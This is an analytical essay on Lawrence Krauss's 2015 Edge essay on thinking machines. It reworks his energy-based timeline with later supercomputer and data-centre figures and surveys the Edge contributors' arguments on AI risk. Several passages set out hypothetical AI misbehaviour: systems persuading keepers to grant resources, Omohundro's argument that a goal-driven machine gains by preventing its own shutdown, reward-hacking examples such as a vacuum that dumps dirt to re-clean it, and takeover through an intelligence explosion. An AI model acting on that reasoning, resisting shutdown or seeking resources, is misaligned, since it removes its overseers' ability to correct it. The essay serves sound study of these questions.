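# Lawrence Krauss's "What, Me Worry?" and the 2015 Edge debate on thinking machines

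## Krauss's essay and the question it answered

In *What, Me Worry?*, a short essay for the website Edge, Lawrence Krauss (2015) wrote that he did not share most of the current concerns about artificial intelligence (AI) and that the prospect of thinking machines excited him. He thought a machine to rival the human mind was a long way off because it would need computers of a very different design. He also thought people had kept control while handing decisions to machines for decades. The essay appeared in January 2015 as one of 186 answers to the question "What do you think about machines that think?" Several other contributors thought advanced AI could be catastrophic and wanted safety research to start at once.

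Krauss, born in New York in 1954, is a theoretical physicist and cosmologist. In 2015 he was a professor at Arizona State University, where he directed the Origins Project, a programme on fundamental questions about the universe. The public knew him mostly for popular books such as *The Physics of Star Trek* and *A Universe from Nothing*. AI was not his field, but Edge did not limit its contributors to specialists. The literary agent John Brockman had started Edge in 1997 to bring scientists and other thinkers before a general audience. Each year he put one question to a large group of them and published the answers together. Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) is 131,500 words long, and its contributors include philosophers, novelists, artists, biologists and the three founders of the AI company DeepMind. The printed version is 541 pages long, according to *Edge.org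 contributors discuss the future of AI*, a reader's guide from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI.

Brockman began his prompt by arguing that the philosophical debates of the 1980s over whether computers can "really" think had led to a newer conversation about how to deal with the AI systems that many people say already exist. He then raised the alarm by citing the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom on "superintelligence", the astronomer Martin Rees on "our final hour", and the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had just made headlines by saying that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". In the rest of the prompt, however, he asked whether AIs would want civil rights, whether they have feelings, and what kind of government they would choose for us. He also told contributors to leave out science fiction films. He did not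 ask anyone to estimate a risk or a date, so a contributor could answer in good faith without discussing catastrophe, as the computer scientist Ursula Martin did when she wrote about salt marshes.

The contributors did not see one another's responses before submitting, according to *Edge Essay*, a note by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2015) on his own answer. Krauss was therefore responding to the prompt and to newspaper coverage from late 2014. He and the contributors who disagreed with him were not replying to each other.

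### Superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

A superintelligence is a machine far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks. Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine that can do all or nearly all such tasks as well as a person. In *A Difficult Topic*, his own answer to Brockman, Bostrom (2015) wrote that the step from human-level AI to superintelligence would probably be quicker than the step from the AI of 2015 to human level. He gave no date for either, and wrote that there was so little information that one should spread one's probabilities broadly over the possible arrival times. He thought the result could be the best or the worst thing in human history. The term "existential risk" refers to the worst outcomes, which are human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

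The usual argument for why the later step would be quicker goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). In a passage that Gizmodo quotes, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all human intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he argued that such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Still, Good's abstract opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

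Good's argument is short, and it skips over what the machine would actually have to do. Thomas Dietterich (2015), in *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion*, filled that in for the Edge collection. Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, disliked the comparison with a nuclear chain reaction, as if researchers were piling up a substance ("Smartonium", he called it) that goes off once there is enough in one place. An explosion would not happen by accident, he argued. It would take a system that carries out four steps again and again:

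1. It runs experiments on the world. Pure reasoning can extend knowledge in mathematics and parts of physics, but nearly everywhere else science advances by collecting evidence.
2. It discovers new simplifying structures. Most interesting reasoning problems are "NP-hard", which means that, as far as anyone knows, the cost of solving them grows exponentially with their size. Better algorithms generally come from finding some regularity that gets round this.
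3. It designs and builds new computing devices and algorithms that exploit those discoveries.
4. It grants the new devices autonomy and resources, so that they can go through the whole cycle themselves and produce still more powerful "offspring".

Dietterich considered automated experiments and automated design already feasible. He knew of no system that had given its own creations autonomy and resources, the only step he called dangerous. Most offspring would fail, as most new software does at first, but with enough reproduction and variation he could not rule out an intelligence explosion. Regulating automated design would be hard to enforce, so he proposed limiting the resources that a design system can pass on. Some people had objected that a devious system might persuade its keepers to give it more resources. Dietterich answered that this makes great science fiction and that engineers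 restrict the resources of new systems every day. This answer is weaker than the rest of his essay, because the objection was about a system that would try to get around its restrictions, and the systems that engineers routinely restricted in 2015 were not trying to do so.

By then the people who took such scenarios seriously had a new organisation, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technology, above all AI. Its co-founders include the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre and the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn, all of whom wrote for the 2015 collection. FLI held its launch event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in May 2014. According to its *Our history*, it brought leading AI builders together with experts in economics, law and ethics in Puerto Rico on 2–5 January 2015, and the meeting also produced an open letter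 on research priorities.

### What Krauss argued

"What, Me Worry?" is the catchphrase of Alfred E. Neuman, the grinning, gap-toothed mascot of the American satirical magazine *Mad*. Smithsonian Magazine's *MAD Magazine's Iconic Alfred E. Neuman Turns 60 This Year* traces his history. According to The Paris Review's *A Boy with No Birthday Turns Sixty* (2016), the editor who first put Neuman on the cover, in 1956, wanted a boy who could keep his sense of humour "while the world is collapsing around him". Krauss does not explain the joke, which can be read either as dismissing worry or as mocking those who dismiss it.

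Krauss begins with the word "think", which he says covers everything in the public debate from simple autonomous decision-making to full self-awareness. His reassurances apply to different ends of that range. He means self-aware machines when he argues that thinking machines are far away, but his examples are elevators and autopilots when he argues that people stay in control.

Before making any argument, Krauss expresses excitement about thinking machines, which he expects to offer ways to improve the human condition and to teach us something about the nature of consciousness. Despite forty years of exponential growth in storage and processing power, he says, thinking computers will need an architecture that "bears little resemblance to current computers", and they are unlikely to become "competitive with consciousness in the near term". To support this, he estimates the electrical power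 a brain-like computer would use and calculates from it a wait of about 120 years. Consciousness is an odd standard for this purpose, because Bostrom and Good were concerned with what a machine can do, and their arguments don't require it to be conscious.

Apart from logistics, Krauss could "imagine no other impediment in principle" to a truly self-aware machine. Another contributor, the computer scientist David Gelernter, would have disagreed. In one of the essays that MIRI excerpted, he argued that happiness is the state of a physical object and so lies outside computation. Krauss agreed with the worriers that self-aware machines can exist, but disagreed with them about timing and control.

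Krauss expects machine decision-making to play a growing part in our lives, which troubles some people, but he points out that it has been going on for decades. Elevators, which he calls rudimentary computers, determine how and when we reach our apartments. Autopilots guide the planes we fly on. Cars decide when they need a service or more air in the tyres, and Krauss thought fully self-driving ones were "probably around the corner". He thinks machines already make better decisions than people do in many routine tasks, if not most, and that we should be glad of it. He argues that we have kept control throughout, because "we create the conditions and initial algorithms that determine the decision-making".

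That is plainly right for an elevator, because engineers chose every rule it follows. It is less plainly right for a program that learns, because someone can write the "initial" algorithm and still not know what it will decide. Peter Norvig (2015), in *Ask Not Can Machines Think, Ask How Machines Fit Into The Mechanisms*, agreed with Krauss on the larger question but noted that a program that adapts to examples can make new mistakes, which may be harder to predict and deal with than the old ones. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist and an economist whose essay also appears in MIRI's guide, went further. They wrote that people program each individual step, but the machine takes billions of steps, and the resulting behaviour is not evident from the program.

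Krauss's second defence does not depend on foresight. He pictures the machine as a partner that becomes more helpful as it becomes more intelligent. In his view, any partnership involves some trust and some loss of control. We keep it up if the benefits outweigh the losses and otherwise "we sever it", and he sees no difference between a human partner and a machine. The most important claim in the essay is that people can end the partnership, because that would limit the harm a bad one could do, but Krauss gives no argument for it. People may not be free to end it. Joscha Bach, another of the contributors whom MIRI excerpted, expected that large companies and governments would be forced to build and use generally intelligent machines or face extinction, and an organisation in that position is not free to stop. The machine might also resist being shut off.

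Krauss urges particular caution in only one area, military command. He knew the subject through the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the magazine behind the Doomsday Clock, which had named him co-president of its board of sponsors in 2008. He writes that it seems worrying to imagine machines in charge of the decisions that lead to "pushing the big red button", or even to a lesser attack. He traces the worry to a belief that good decisions in a crisis, such as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, depend as much on intuition and personal communication as on rational analysis, and that machines will lack the first two. He then argues against most of this worry. Intuition, he says, comes from experience, which a machine can presumably acquire, and communication is no longer limited to telephones and face-to-face talks. With enough redundancies and safeguards, he thinks, machine decisions "even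 in the case of violent hostilities" need not be worse than human ones. He may be right, but redundancy protects best against parts that fail independently, and if every copy of a system shares the same bad judgement, the back-up will repeat the original's mistake.

Krauss turns from possible worries to physics at the end of the essay. Machines already do much of the calculating in science. Most graduate students in physics depend on Mathematica, a program that does the symbolic algebra Krauss did by hand when he was a student. He wants to know what machines will find interesting when they choose the questions as well as the answers, and whether they will do physics the way we do. He supposes that quantum computers, if they ever become practical, will have a better "intuitive" grasp of quantum phenomena than people do, and he wonders when the first machine will win a Nobel Prize.

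### What he did not discuss

A machine that picks its own questions has, in some sense, aims of its own. This is as close as Krauss comes to the problem that occupied Bostrom, and he treats it only as something to look forward to. He does not consider a machine that pursues goals its makers never intended, or one that resists being switched off. He also does not mention an intelligence explosion, although Brockman had mentioned "superintelligence" to every contributor.

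Anyone who summarizes Krauss's position as "runaway intelligence is distant and overblown" credits him with a verdict on an argument he did not take up, since nothing in the essay corresponds to "runaway." "Distant" is fair, given the 120 years. "Overblown" is also reasonable, because he does not share most of the concerns, though "most" implies that he shares a few, and military command is the only one he names.

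The omission is defensible in a short essay if the machine that starts Good's chain is more than a century away, because the explosion is then at least that far away too. But this defense depends entirely on the timing estimate. It also assumes that the chain has to start with something like a complete artificial mind, whereas none of Dietterich's four steps requires self-awareness or a computer with the capacity of a brain.

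### Other sceptics in the collection

Several people much closer to the subject than Krauss took a similar view. Rodney Brooks (2015), in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, called fears of runaway AI "not even remotely well grounded". Brooks, a roboticist who had directed MIT's main AI laboratory, thought that people saw a machine perform one task and credited it with the general competence a human would bring to that task. A program could label a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy but be unable to tell a robot where to reach to pick the baby up. Norvig, then a director of research at Google, accused Good of treating intelligence as a "monolithic superpower", when many problems do not yield to it. He had just spent an hour thinking about the Middle East without finding a solution, and doubted that a mind a thousand times faster would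 have found one. Tomaso Poggio (2015), who studied brains and machines at MIT, argued in *Turing+" Questions* that intelligence was one word for many rather independent problems, so there was little reason to fear that a superhuman machine would appear suddenly. Even recognising objects and recognising faces, he noted, involve distinct parts of the visual cortex.

These arguments differ from Krauss's and from each other. None of the three men relied on energy or hardware, so their case does not depend on Krauss's estimate, but it has gaps. Norvig granted that intelligence does help with many problems, and the case for danger requires only some of those. He also cited computational complexity, the same body of theory that Dietterich used, to show that no amount of cleverness will solve some problems. Dietterich read the theory more cautiously. He wrote that an explosion would need a steady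 supply of new shortcuts, but that few computer scientists would claim their research had reached its limits.

The sceptics of a sudden takeover still saw risks. Norvig worried most that autonomous systems would displace workers faster than earlier technologies had, and he wanted safety nets ready. Poggio said he was not afraid of thinking machines, but he still asked for safety measures, ethical guidelines and probably constant monitoring, perhaps by an independent international body. Krauss asked for caution only in the command of weapons.

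## The energy estimate behind "not in the near term"

Krauss's case for putting thinking machines far off rests on one paragraph, which contains the only calculation in his essay. It compares the power that a computer with the "storage and processing capability of the human mind" would draw with the power that a brain draws, and works out how long engineers would need to close the gap. The steps are these:

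1. With the electronics of the time, the computer would need more than 10 terawatts (10¹³ watts). Krauss put this within a factor of two of the power consumption of all humanity.
2. The brain uses about 10 watts, so the computer is worse by a factor of 10¹², a million million.
3. Over the previous decade the number of operations per second that computers performed for each watt had doubled about every three years.
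4. Forty doublings multiply efficiency by about 10¹², and at three years each they take 120 years, until about 2135.

The arithmetic is right. The wait in years is 3 × log₂(starting power ÷ target power), which gives 119.6 here. Each factor of ten in either power figure changes the wait by almost exactly ten years, so small errors hardly matter. If the brain used 20 watts instead of 10, the wait would be three years shorter. Only an error of several factors of ten would change the estimate substantially, and the 10-terawatt figure could be that far off. Krauss gives no source for it and doesn't explain what kind of computer he had in mind or how closely it would imitate a brain.

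### The 10-watt target

Krauss estimates when a computer will use as little power as the brain, but a machine can matter long before that. A large power station produces about a gigawatt (10⁹ watts). By Krauss's figures, a brain-equivalent computer that ran on 1 gigawatt would need a 10⁴ improvement in energy efficiency, which is 13.3 doublings or 40 years, and would arrive in about 2055. One that ran on 100 megawatts would need a 10⁵ improvement, which is 16.6 doublings or about 50 years, and would arrive in about 2065.

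Krauss may have meant "competitive" partly in the economic sense. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, a gigawatt costs $100,000 an hour, and few employers would pay that for one mind. A 500-kilowatt machine would use $50 of electricity an hour, which is closer to a skilled professional's wage, and on Krauss's figures it would arrive in about 2088. That date is relevant if the worry is mass unemployment, but the arguments of Bostrom and Good don't need the machine to be affordable to employers. A government or a large company might well devote a power station to a single machine that could design better machines.

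Krauss's conclusion is still defensible with a different target, since 2055 was not the near term in 2015 either. Changing the starting figure makes more difference.

### How much computing a brain does

Comparing the 10 terawatts with estimates of the brain requires converting them into floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), the usual measure of computing speed. The Green500 list ranks supercomputers by FLOP/s per watt. In the November 2014 edition, the German machine L-CSC ranked first and was the only one above 5 billion (TOP500, 2014). Its exact figure was 5.27 billion, according to *German supercomputer is a world champion in saving engergy* (2014). At that efficiency, 10 terawatts would have supported 5.3 × 10²² FLOP/s. Tianhe-2, the fastest supercomputer of the day, managed 1.9 billion per watt, which would give a total of 1.9 × 10²².

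Both totals are far above the most careful estimate of what the brain does. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods. The first estimates the arithmetic needed to reproduce the signals neurons send one another and the changes that make up learning. It gave a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The second estimates what a computer needs to do the job of one part of the brain, such as the retina. The third starts from the physical limits on what the brain could compute with its energy, and the fourth from how quickly it moves information around. In a summary published by his employer, Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, given the right software. He put the probability that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed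 at less than 10%.

The computer that Krauss's figure implies is about 50 million times more powerful than the first of these numbers and about 50 times more powerful than the second. His figure is hard to accept as a measure of the brain itself, as the energy method shows. By Landauer's principle, a result in thermodynamics, erasing one bit of information takes at least *kT* ln 2 of energy, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At body temperature that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a brain running on 10 watts can erase at most about 3.4 × 10²¹ bits a second. An ordinary floating-point operation erases many bits, so the brain can't be doing 5 × 10²² such operations a second, or even 1.9 × 10²², in the way that ordinary computers do them.

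So if the 10-terawatt figure is right for some machine, most of that machine's work must be overhead from imitating one kind of hardware on another. A simulation that followed the chemistry of every cell in real time might well need that much power. Carlsmith instead estimated the computation needed to perform the same tasks as a brain, which is the relevant quantity for anyone who worries about what machines will be able to do.

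The table below keeps Krauss's three-year doubling time and L-CSC's efficiency, and varies only the amount of computing. "Already" means the best hardware of 2014 was efficient enough.

| Computing needed (FLOP/s) | Power at 2014 efficiency | 1 gigawatt | 100 megawatts | 500 kilowatts | 10 watts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 × 10²² (Krauss's 10 terawatts) | 10 terawatts | 2055 | 2065 | 2088 | 2135 |
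| 10²¹ (Carlsmith: unlikely to need more) | 190 gigawatts | 2038 | 2048 | 2071 | 2117 |
| 10¹⁷ (top of the range from neuron signals) | 19 megawatts | already | already | 2031 | 2078 |
| 10¹⁵ (Carlsmith: probably enough) | 190 kilowatts | already | already | already | 2058 |

By the figures in the last two rows, electricity was no obstacle to building at least one such machine when Krauss wrote. The software was missing, and we can't predict from trends in efficiency when someone will write it.

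These estimates are very uncertain. The gap between 10¹³, the bottom of the range from neuron signals, and 10²¹ is eight factors of ten, or 80 years on Krauss's scale. Neuroscientists disagree about how much of the detail in a neuron matters to what the brain can do, and an estimate in FLOP/s leaves out memory and the speed of moving data, either of which can limit a computer. Carlsmith's numbers show that nobody could have used this method to derive a date to within a few decades, though they don't show that Krauss's date, which he gave without any range, was wrong.

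### Efficiency and power since 2014

Krauss's doubling time has held up well for the machines he was probably thinking of. The French system KAIROS came first in the June 2026 Green500 list (TOP500, 2026), with 73.28 billion operations per second per watt. That is 13.9 times L-CSC's figure, so efficiency doubled 3.8 times in eleven years and seven months, or once every 3.05 years.

The gains reached the largest machines too. In June 2014, TOP500 (2014) estimated by extrapolating from the most efficient system of the time that a computer performing 10¹⁸ operations a second would draw about 225 megawatts. By November 2026, the American supercomputer El Capitan was performing 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second on 29.69 megawatts, according to the Ukrainian trade press article *Ефект плато в ексафлопсну еру. Що показав 68-й рейтинг TOP500* (Компьютерное Обозрение, 2026).

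Krauss also wrote that each doubling requires "a relatively radical change in technology", but this claim is less well supported by the record. L-CSC got its efficiency from graphics processors, chips that do many simple calculations at once, and KAIROS uses newer ones. Nearly four doublings came from improving a kind of machine that already existed in 2014.

AI chips have improved faster. *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), by the research group Epoch AI, reports that their efficiency has grown by 40% a year, doubling every two years. At that rate, Krauss's 120 years become 80, and his gigawatt machine arrives in about 2042.

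Changing the arithmetic also brought a large gain. The Green500 benchmark uses 64-bit numbers, which carry about sixteen decimal digits. Neural networks work with much less precise numbers, so chip designers built circuits that multiply whole blocks of 16-bit numbers in one step. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip, reaches 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per second per watt, over 250 times L-CSC's figure. This comparison overstates the H100's advantage, because it sets a chip's rated peak against the measured performance of a complete computer. Running both kinds of arithmetic on one machine gives a fairer measure. IT-Online reports that El Capitan is 9.2 times faster on a benchmark that allows mixed precision than on the standard one. LineShine, a Chinese system without graphics processors, is only 3.6 times faster.

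This partly vindicates Krauss, who expected thinking computers to need a very different architecture. A factor of nine equals almost ten years of progress on his trend. AI chips compute differently from the processors in a 2015 laptop, but the change was much smaller than the one he described. They are still digital chips made of transistors, and their designers started from the graphics processors already in use when he wrote.

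Companies also used far more power, which Krauss's calculation leaves out. The largest AI data centre is now Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by SpaceXAI. Epoch AI puts the power capacity of its computing hardware at 1,246 megawatts, followed by 1,037 megawatts at New Carlisle, a site that Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic. These figures are estimates from satellite images, permits and similar evidence. Such estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). On 6 November, that ranking still had Colossus 2 in second place at 946 megawatts. Average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity. Even so, the hypothetical gigawatt computer above is now roughly the size of a real site, and Microsoft is building a site in Wisconsin that should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

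Colossus 2 has the computing power of about 1.475 million H100s. Each H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second, so the site's peak is about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. That is above the level Carlsmith thought the brain was unlikely to exceed, but only about one thirty-sixth of the computing power that Krauss's 10 terawatts could have run in 2014. A computer with all of that power, built at the efficiency of Colossus 2 and using 16-bit arithmetic, would draw about 45 gigawatts. This is one and a half times the capacity of all the world's AI data centres in late 2025, which Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts at about 30 gigawatts. Nobody could run such a machine today, but it would need far less electricity than the 10,000 gigawatts Krauss estimated.

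Extra power has contributed more to this growth than better chips have. Epoch AI found that since 2024 the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, while the record for power has doubled every ten. Computing capacity has therefore doubled 1.7 times a year and power 1.2 times. The difference, half a doubling a year, is what would result if efficiency doubled every two years. Krauss asked only how fast efficiency would improve, so his method could not have captured most of the increase in the largest sites' computing capacity.

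### Matching the brain and matching its abilities

The brain still uses far less power than computer hardware. One H100 supplies about the 10¹⁵ FLOP/s that Carlsmith thought was probably enough, and it draws some 700 watts, 70 times Krauss's figure of 10 watts for the brain. If the true requirement is 10²¹ FLOP/s, H100s would draw about 70 million times as much power as the brain. The brain also needs little energy to learn. A 10-watt brain uses about 1,750 kilowatt-hours in its first twenty years, and Colossus 2 at full capacity uses that much in five seconds.

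How many minds the same site could support depends almost entirely on which estimate of the brain's computing power one accepts. At 10²¹ FLOP/s per brain, Colossus 2 has enough computing power for one and a half brains, and at 10¹⁵ it has enough for one and a half million. Carlsmith assumed the right software, which he warned might be very hard to create, so a site could pass every threshold in the table without running anything that resembles a mind.

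A machine can also match one of the brain's abilities without matching its hardware. Mathematica, Krauss's own example, does algebra on an ordinary computer with a tiny fraction of the power he thought a mind would need. An estimate of the brain's computation is therefore not a minimum for any particular task, which may take far less or far more depending on the algorithm.

Brooks's warning against inferring competence from performance applies here. Algebra is a narrow skill, and a program that does it with little energy is weak evidence that general competence will also need little energy. Krauss could have argued that flexible thought, unlike algebra, has no shortcut and that a machine would have to reproduce what the brain does in full detail. He never did, although his timeline depends on something like that being true.

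## The case for concern from contributors linked to the Future of Life Institute

Seven of the Edge contributors who warned about advanced AI, including FLI co-founders Tegmark, Tallinn and Aguirre, had some link to the institute. None of the seven was replying to Krauss, even where they contradicted him.

Most of the others took part in FLI's Puerto Rico conference. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who wrote the standard AI textbook with Norvig, was on its organising committee, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). Bostrom spoke in the session on the intelligence explosion, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, was on the panel. In a passage quoted in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, Russell says he also served on FLI's advisory board. Bostrom did too, according to Gizmodo's *Prominent Scientists Sign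 Letter of Warning About AI Risks*. Omohundro had the weakest connection to FLI. The Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) does not list him among the participants, and he was linked to FLI through MIRI, which he advised, as did Russell and Tallinn.

FLI's open letter had more than 70 signatures by 11 January 2015, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, which Tallinn also co-founded. The total later passed 8,000, but it is a poor measure of how many people feared a catastrophe, because the letter asked only for research on making AI "robust and beneficial". Norvig signed it and had helped organise the conference, although he doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen.

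The seven agreed with Krauss on much. Tegmark (2015), in *Let's Get Prepared!*, described his own brain as a powerful computer made of quarks and electrons, and knew of no law of physics against building a more intelligent one. He also complained that many journalists seemed unable to write about AI without a picture of a robot holding a gun. Omohundro (2015), in *2014—A Turning Point in AI And Robotics*, cited a McKinsey forecast that AI and robotics would create more than $50 trillion of economic value by 2025. The seven differed from Krauss on how reassuring a long wait for more intelligent machines would be, and on whether people would stay in control.

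### Whether a long wait is reassuring

Tegmark reported that most of the AI researchers at the conference put the odds of human-level AI "during our lifetime" above 50%. If they were right, Krauss's 120 years is far too long, but the poll is weak evidence. Tegmark doesn't say how many people answered or how the question was worded, and a lifetime could mean thirty years to one researcher and sixty to another. The group was also self-selected. Participants included staff from MIRI and from Bostrom's institute at Oxford, and researchers who thought the subject silly had little reason to travel to Puerto Rico for a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" The poll is enough to support Tegmark's own conclusion, which was only that it would be foolish to dismiss the possibility as science fiction.

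Some of the organisers themselves expected a long wait for human-level AI. DeepMind's founders, Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman (2015), wrote in their Edge essay that it would take "a generation of talented researchers". They welcomed the delay because it would give people time to work on safety and ethics.

Aguirre (2015), a physicist like Krauss, was even more doubtful. He gave general-purpose AI, meaning a system that forms abstract concepts from experience, plans with them and acts on the results, about a 1% chance within ten years and 10% within thirty. Like Krauss, he cited a shortage of computing power, but he was concerned with the computation needed to find a mind's design rather than the power needed to run one. Evolution took millions of generations of creatures living among other evolving creatures. He suspected that engineers would need nearly as much computation, which would put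 the goal out of reach for many decades even if computers kept improving exponentially.

This argument is better than Krauss's because it deals with the missing software as well as the hardware. Its weak point is the assumption that engineers have to search almost as wastefully as evolution did, when they can start from what people already know and have written down.

Aguirre, unlike Krauss, also allowed for being wrong. Each of his percentages is roughly the probability that his analysis is mistaken, multiplied by a figure closer to what AI experts believed. If the experts' figure for thirty years was 50%, for example, his 10% means he gave himself a one-in-five chance of being mistaken.

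A 10% chance was enough to worry Aguirre. He was frustrated by people who say they expect one outcome and so don't worry about another. That reasoning is fine for small matters, he wrote, but even 99% confidence is too little when humanity's future is at stake. Nobody would have built the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, if there had been a 1% chance of its producing black holes that consumed the world. Physicists went ahead because they had extremely compelling arguments that it would not.

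Russell, Tegmark and the Oxford researcher Daniel Dewey used a milder comparison in the paper behind FLI's letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). They argued that, just as people insure their homes against fire without thinking a fire likely, a modest investment in safety research is justified if the risk is not negligible. The insurance comparison supports spending some money, while the collider comparison supports keeping the machine off until someone has shown that it is safe. Aguirre did not ask for that in 2015, when he wrote that people neither could nor should stop the development of AI generally. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), however, he called for closing "the gates" to human-level AI and superintelligence.

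Russell doubted that anyone could be sure of a long wait. In his Edge essay, titled *Will They Make Us Better People?* in the printed book, he recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford said in 1933 that nobody would ever extract useful energy from atoms. Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The research-priorities paper also cites the Astronomer Royal Richard Woolley, who called interplanetary travel "utter bilge" in 1956, the year before the first satellite was launched.

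These cases show that an eminent scientist can confidently dismiss a technology and be wrong, but not how often that happens. The psychologist Steven Pinker pointed out in his Edge essay that experts have also predicted many things that never happened, such as nuclear-powered cars, underwater cities and colonies on Mars. Szilárd's example is less frightening than it first sounds, because nine years passed between his idea and the first working reactor. But it does count against Krauss's method, because no trend in hardware could have predicted the day Szilárd had his idea.

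Yudkowsky (2015), by contrast, wrote in *The Value Loading Problem* that his concern about superintelligence did not mean he thought it would come soon. He argued that more powerful minds have larger effects, so most of what is at stake in the future depends on what such machines do, whenever they arrive. He borrowed an analogy from Russell. If a more advanced alien civilisation sent a radio message that it would arrive in sixty years, nobody would shrug and say that sixty years is a long time, least of all someone with children.

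The analogy is a good argument against indifference, and it would work nearly as well with Krauss's 120 years. But it assumes that the arrival is certain and its date is known, and neither was true of superintelligence. It also leaves open what people should do in the sixty years. If the preparations take ten years and will be much easier near the end, a sensible planner might wait.

### Whether people stay in control

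Krauss thought that people keep control because they write the initial algorithms. Russell's essay explains how they could write all the code and still get decisions they hate. In the standard approach to AI, a designer gives the machine a "utility function", a rule that scores every possible outcome. For each action it could take, the machine estimates the probability of each outcome, multiplies it by the outcome's score and adds up the results. It then picks the action with the highest total. Researchers had put great effort into the estimates and the search for the best action, but had taken the scores as given, as economists usually do. Their improvements make a machine better at making decisions, which Russell said "is not the same as making better decisions". The well-known example is a machine whose only goal is to maximise the number of paper clips. Its decisions would be stupid even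 though it might invent incredible technologies while turning all the matter within reach into paper clips.

Russell and colleagues give a more everyday example. A robot vacuum cleaner that can empty its own container is told to clean up as much dirt as possible. Its best policy is to dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again, forever. The designer should have asked for a clean floor. The mistake would harm nobody, because the owner would notice and switch the robot off, which is roughly how Krauss pictured the relationship between people and machines in general. The disagreement is about whether people will notice and be able to correct such mistakes when the machine is far more capable than they are.

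Yudkowsky argued that developers might not notice they had given a machine the wrong goal. He imagined developers who teach a machine what is valuable by showing it pictures of happy, smiling people. At first the machine makes people smile, and the developers conclude that their method works. Later it becomes clever enough to invent molecular nanotechnology and fills the universe with tiny smiling faces, which score even better. This is what the developers programmed, though not what they wanted. They could not have found the mistake by testing the machine while it was weak, because at that stage the right goal and the wrong goal led to the same behaviour.

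Yudkowsky thought a machine clever enough for nanotechnology might well understand what its makers had meant and not care. He relied on David Hume's 1739 observation that no set of facts about how the world is establishes how it ought to be. For any mind that prefers a flourishing civilisation to a heap of paper clips, one can describe a second mind with the same knowledge and the opposite preference. More intelligence would improve the second mind's plans without changing its preference. A clever machine therefore need not be kind, though the argument does not show how likely engineers are to build the second mind.

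Pinker disagreed about that likelihood. The designers of food processors and table saws had built in safeguards as they went along, and he found it bizarre to suppose that roboticists would not. He thought AI progress was slow and would leave plenty of time for feedback, "with humans wielding the screwdriver at every stage". If he was right about the pace, somebody would probably catch the smiling-faces machine at an intermediate stage, when it began to prefer photographs of smiles to cheerful people. Yudkowsky wrote that developers "may have to get it right the first time". His story works only if there is something like an intelligence explosion, a jump in ability large enough to skip those stages. Russell's argument does not depend on such a jump, because his distinction applies even to a vacuum cleaner.

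Aguirre, by contrast, thought the first general-purpose AI would probably be "in a word—insane". Human minds are only fairly stable, even though evolution has tested them in harsh environments over a very long time. AI researchers would be combining separate systems for vision, language and planning, many of them hard to inspect, and he guessed that the first combinations would barely work. He partly accepted that an unstable machine would be less of a threat because it would be bad at carrying out plans, and he thought progress might stall near the human level until someone built a stable design. But he also thought a flawed machine might still work well enough to improve itself. He said that all of this was intuition, and he hoped he was wrong.

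Omohundro's essay bears most directly on Krauss's belief that people can always end a bad partnership. He argued that roughly rational systems with almost any goal tend to acquire the same subgoals, which he called "rational drives". Such systems will usually do better at their main task if they prevent people from turning them off, gain computing power and money, and make copies of themselves.

The argument about the off switch doesn't assume that a machine has a survival instinct. Suppose a machine expects to achieve something worth *V*, by its own scoring, if it keeps running, and nothing if someone turns it off. If it estimates the probability of a shutdown as *p*, then preventing the shutdown is worth *p* × *V* to it, and it will do so whenever that means giving up less than *p* × *V*. Pinker asked why an AI system would want to disable its safeguards. On Omohundro's account, the goal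 people gave it is a sufficient motive. Krauss wrote that he saw no difference between a human partner and a machine. The comparison may hold in a way he did not intend, because a person who stands to lose a great deal from a separation may also fight it.

Under the formula, a machine has an incentive to avoid shutdown only if it can foresee the shutdown and act to prevent it, which ruled out almost every system of 2015. The incentive is small if the task is nearly finished, and designers can try to remove it by changing the scores so that the machine gains nothing by staying on. Russell and colleagues called systems that do not resist shutdown or changes to their goals "corrigible", and thought that research on them looked tractable. Omohundro described his drives as tendencies that careful designers could counter by building in human values.

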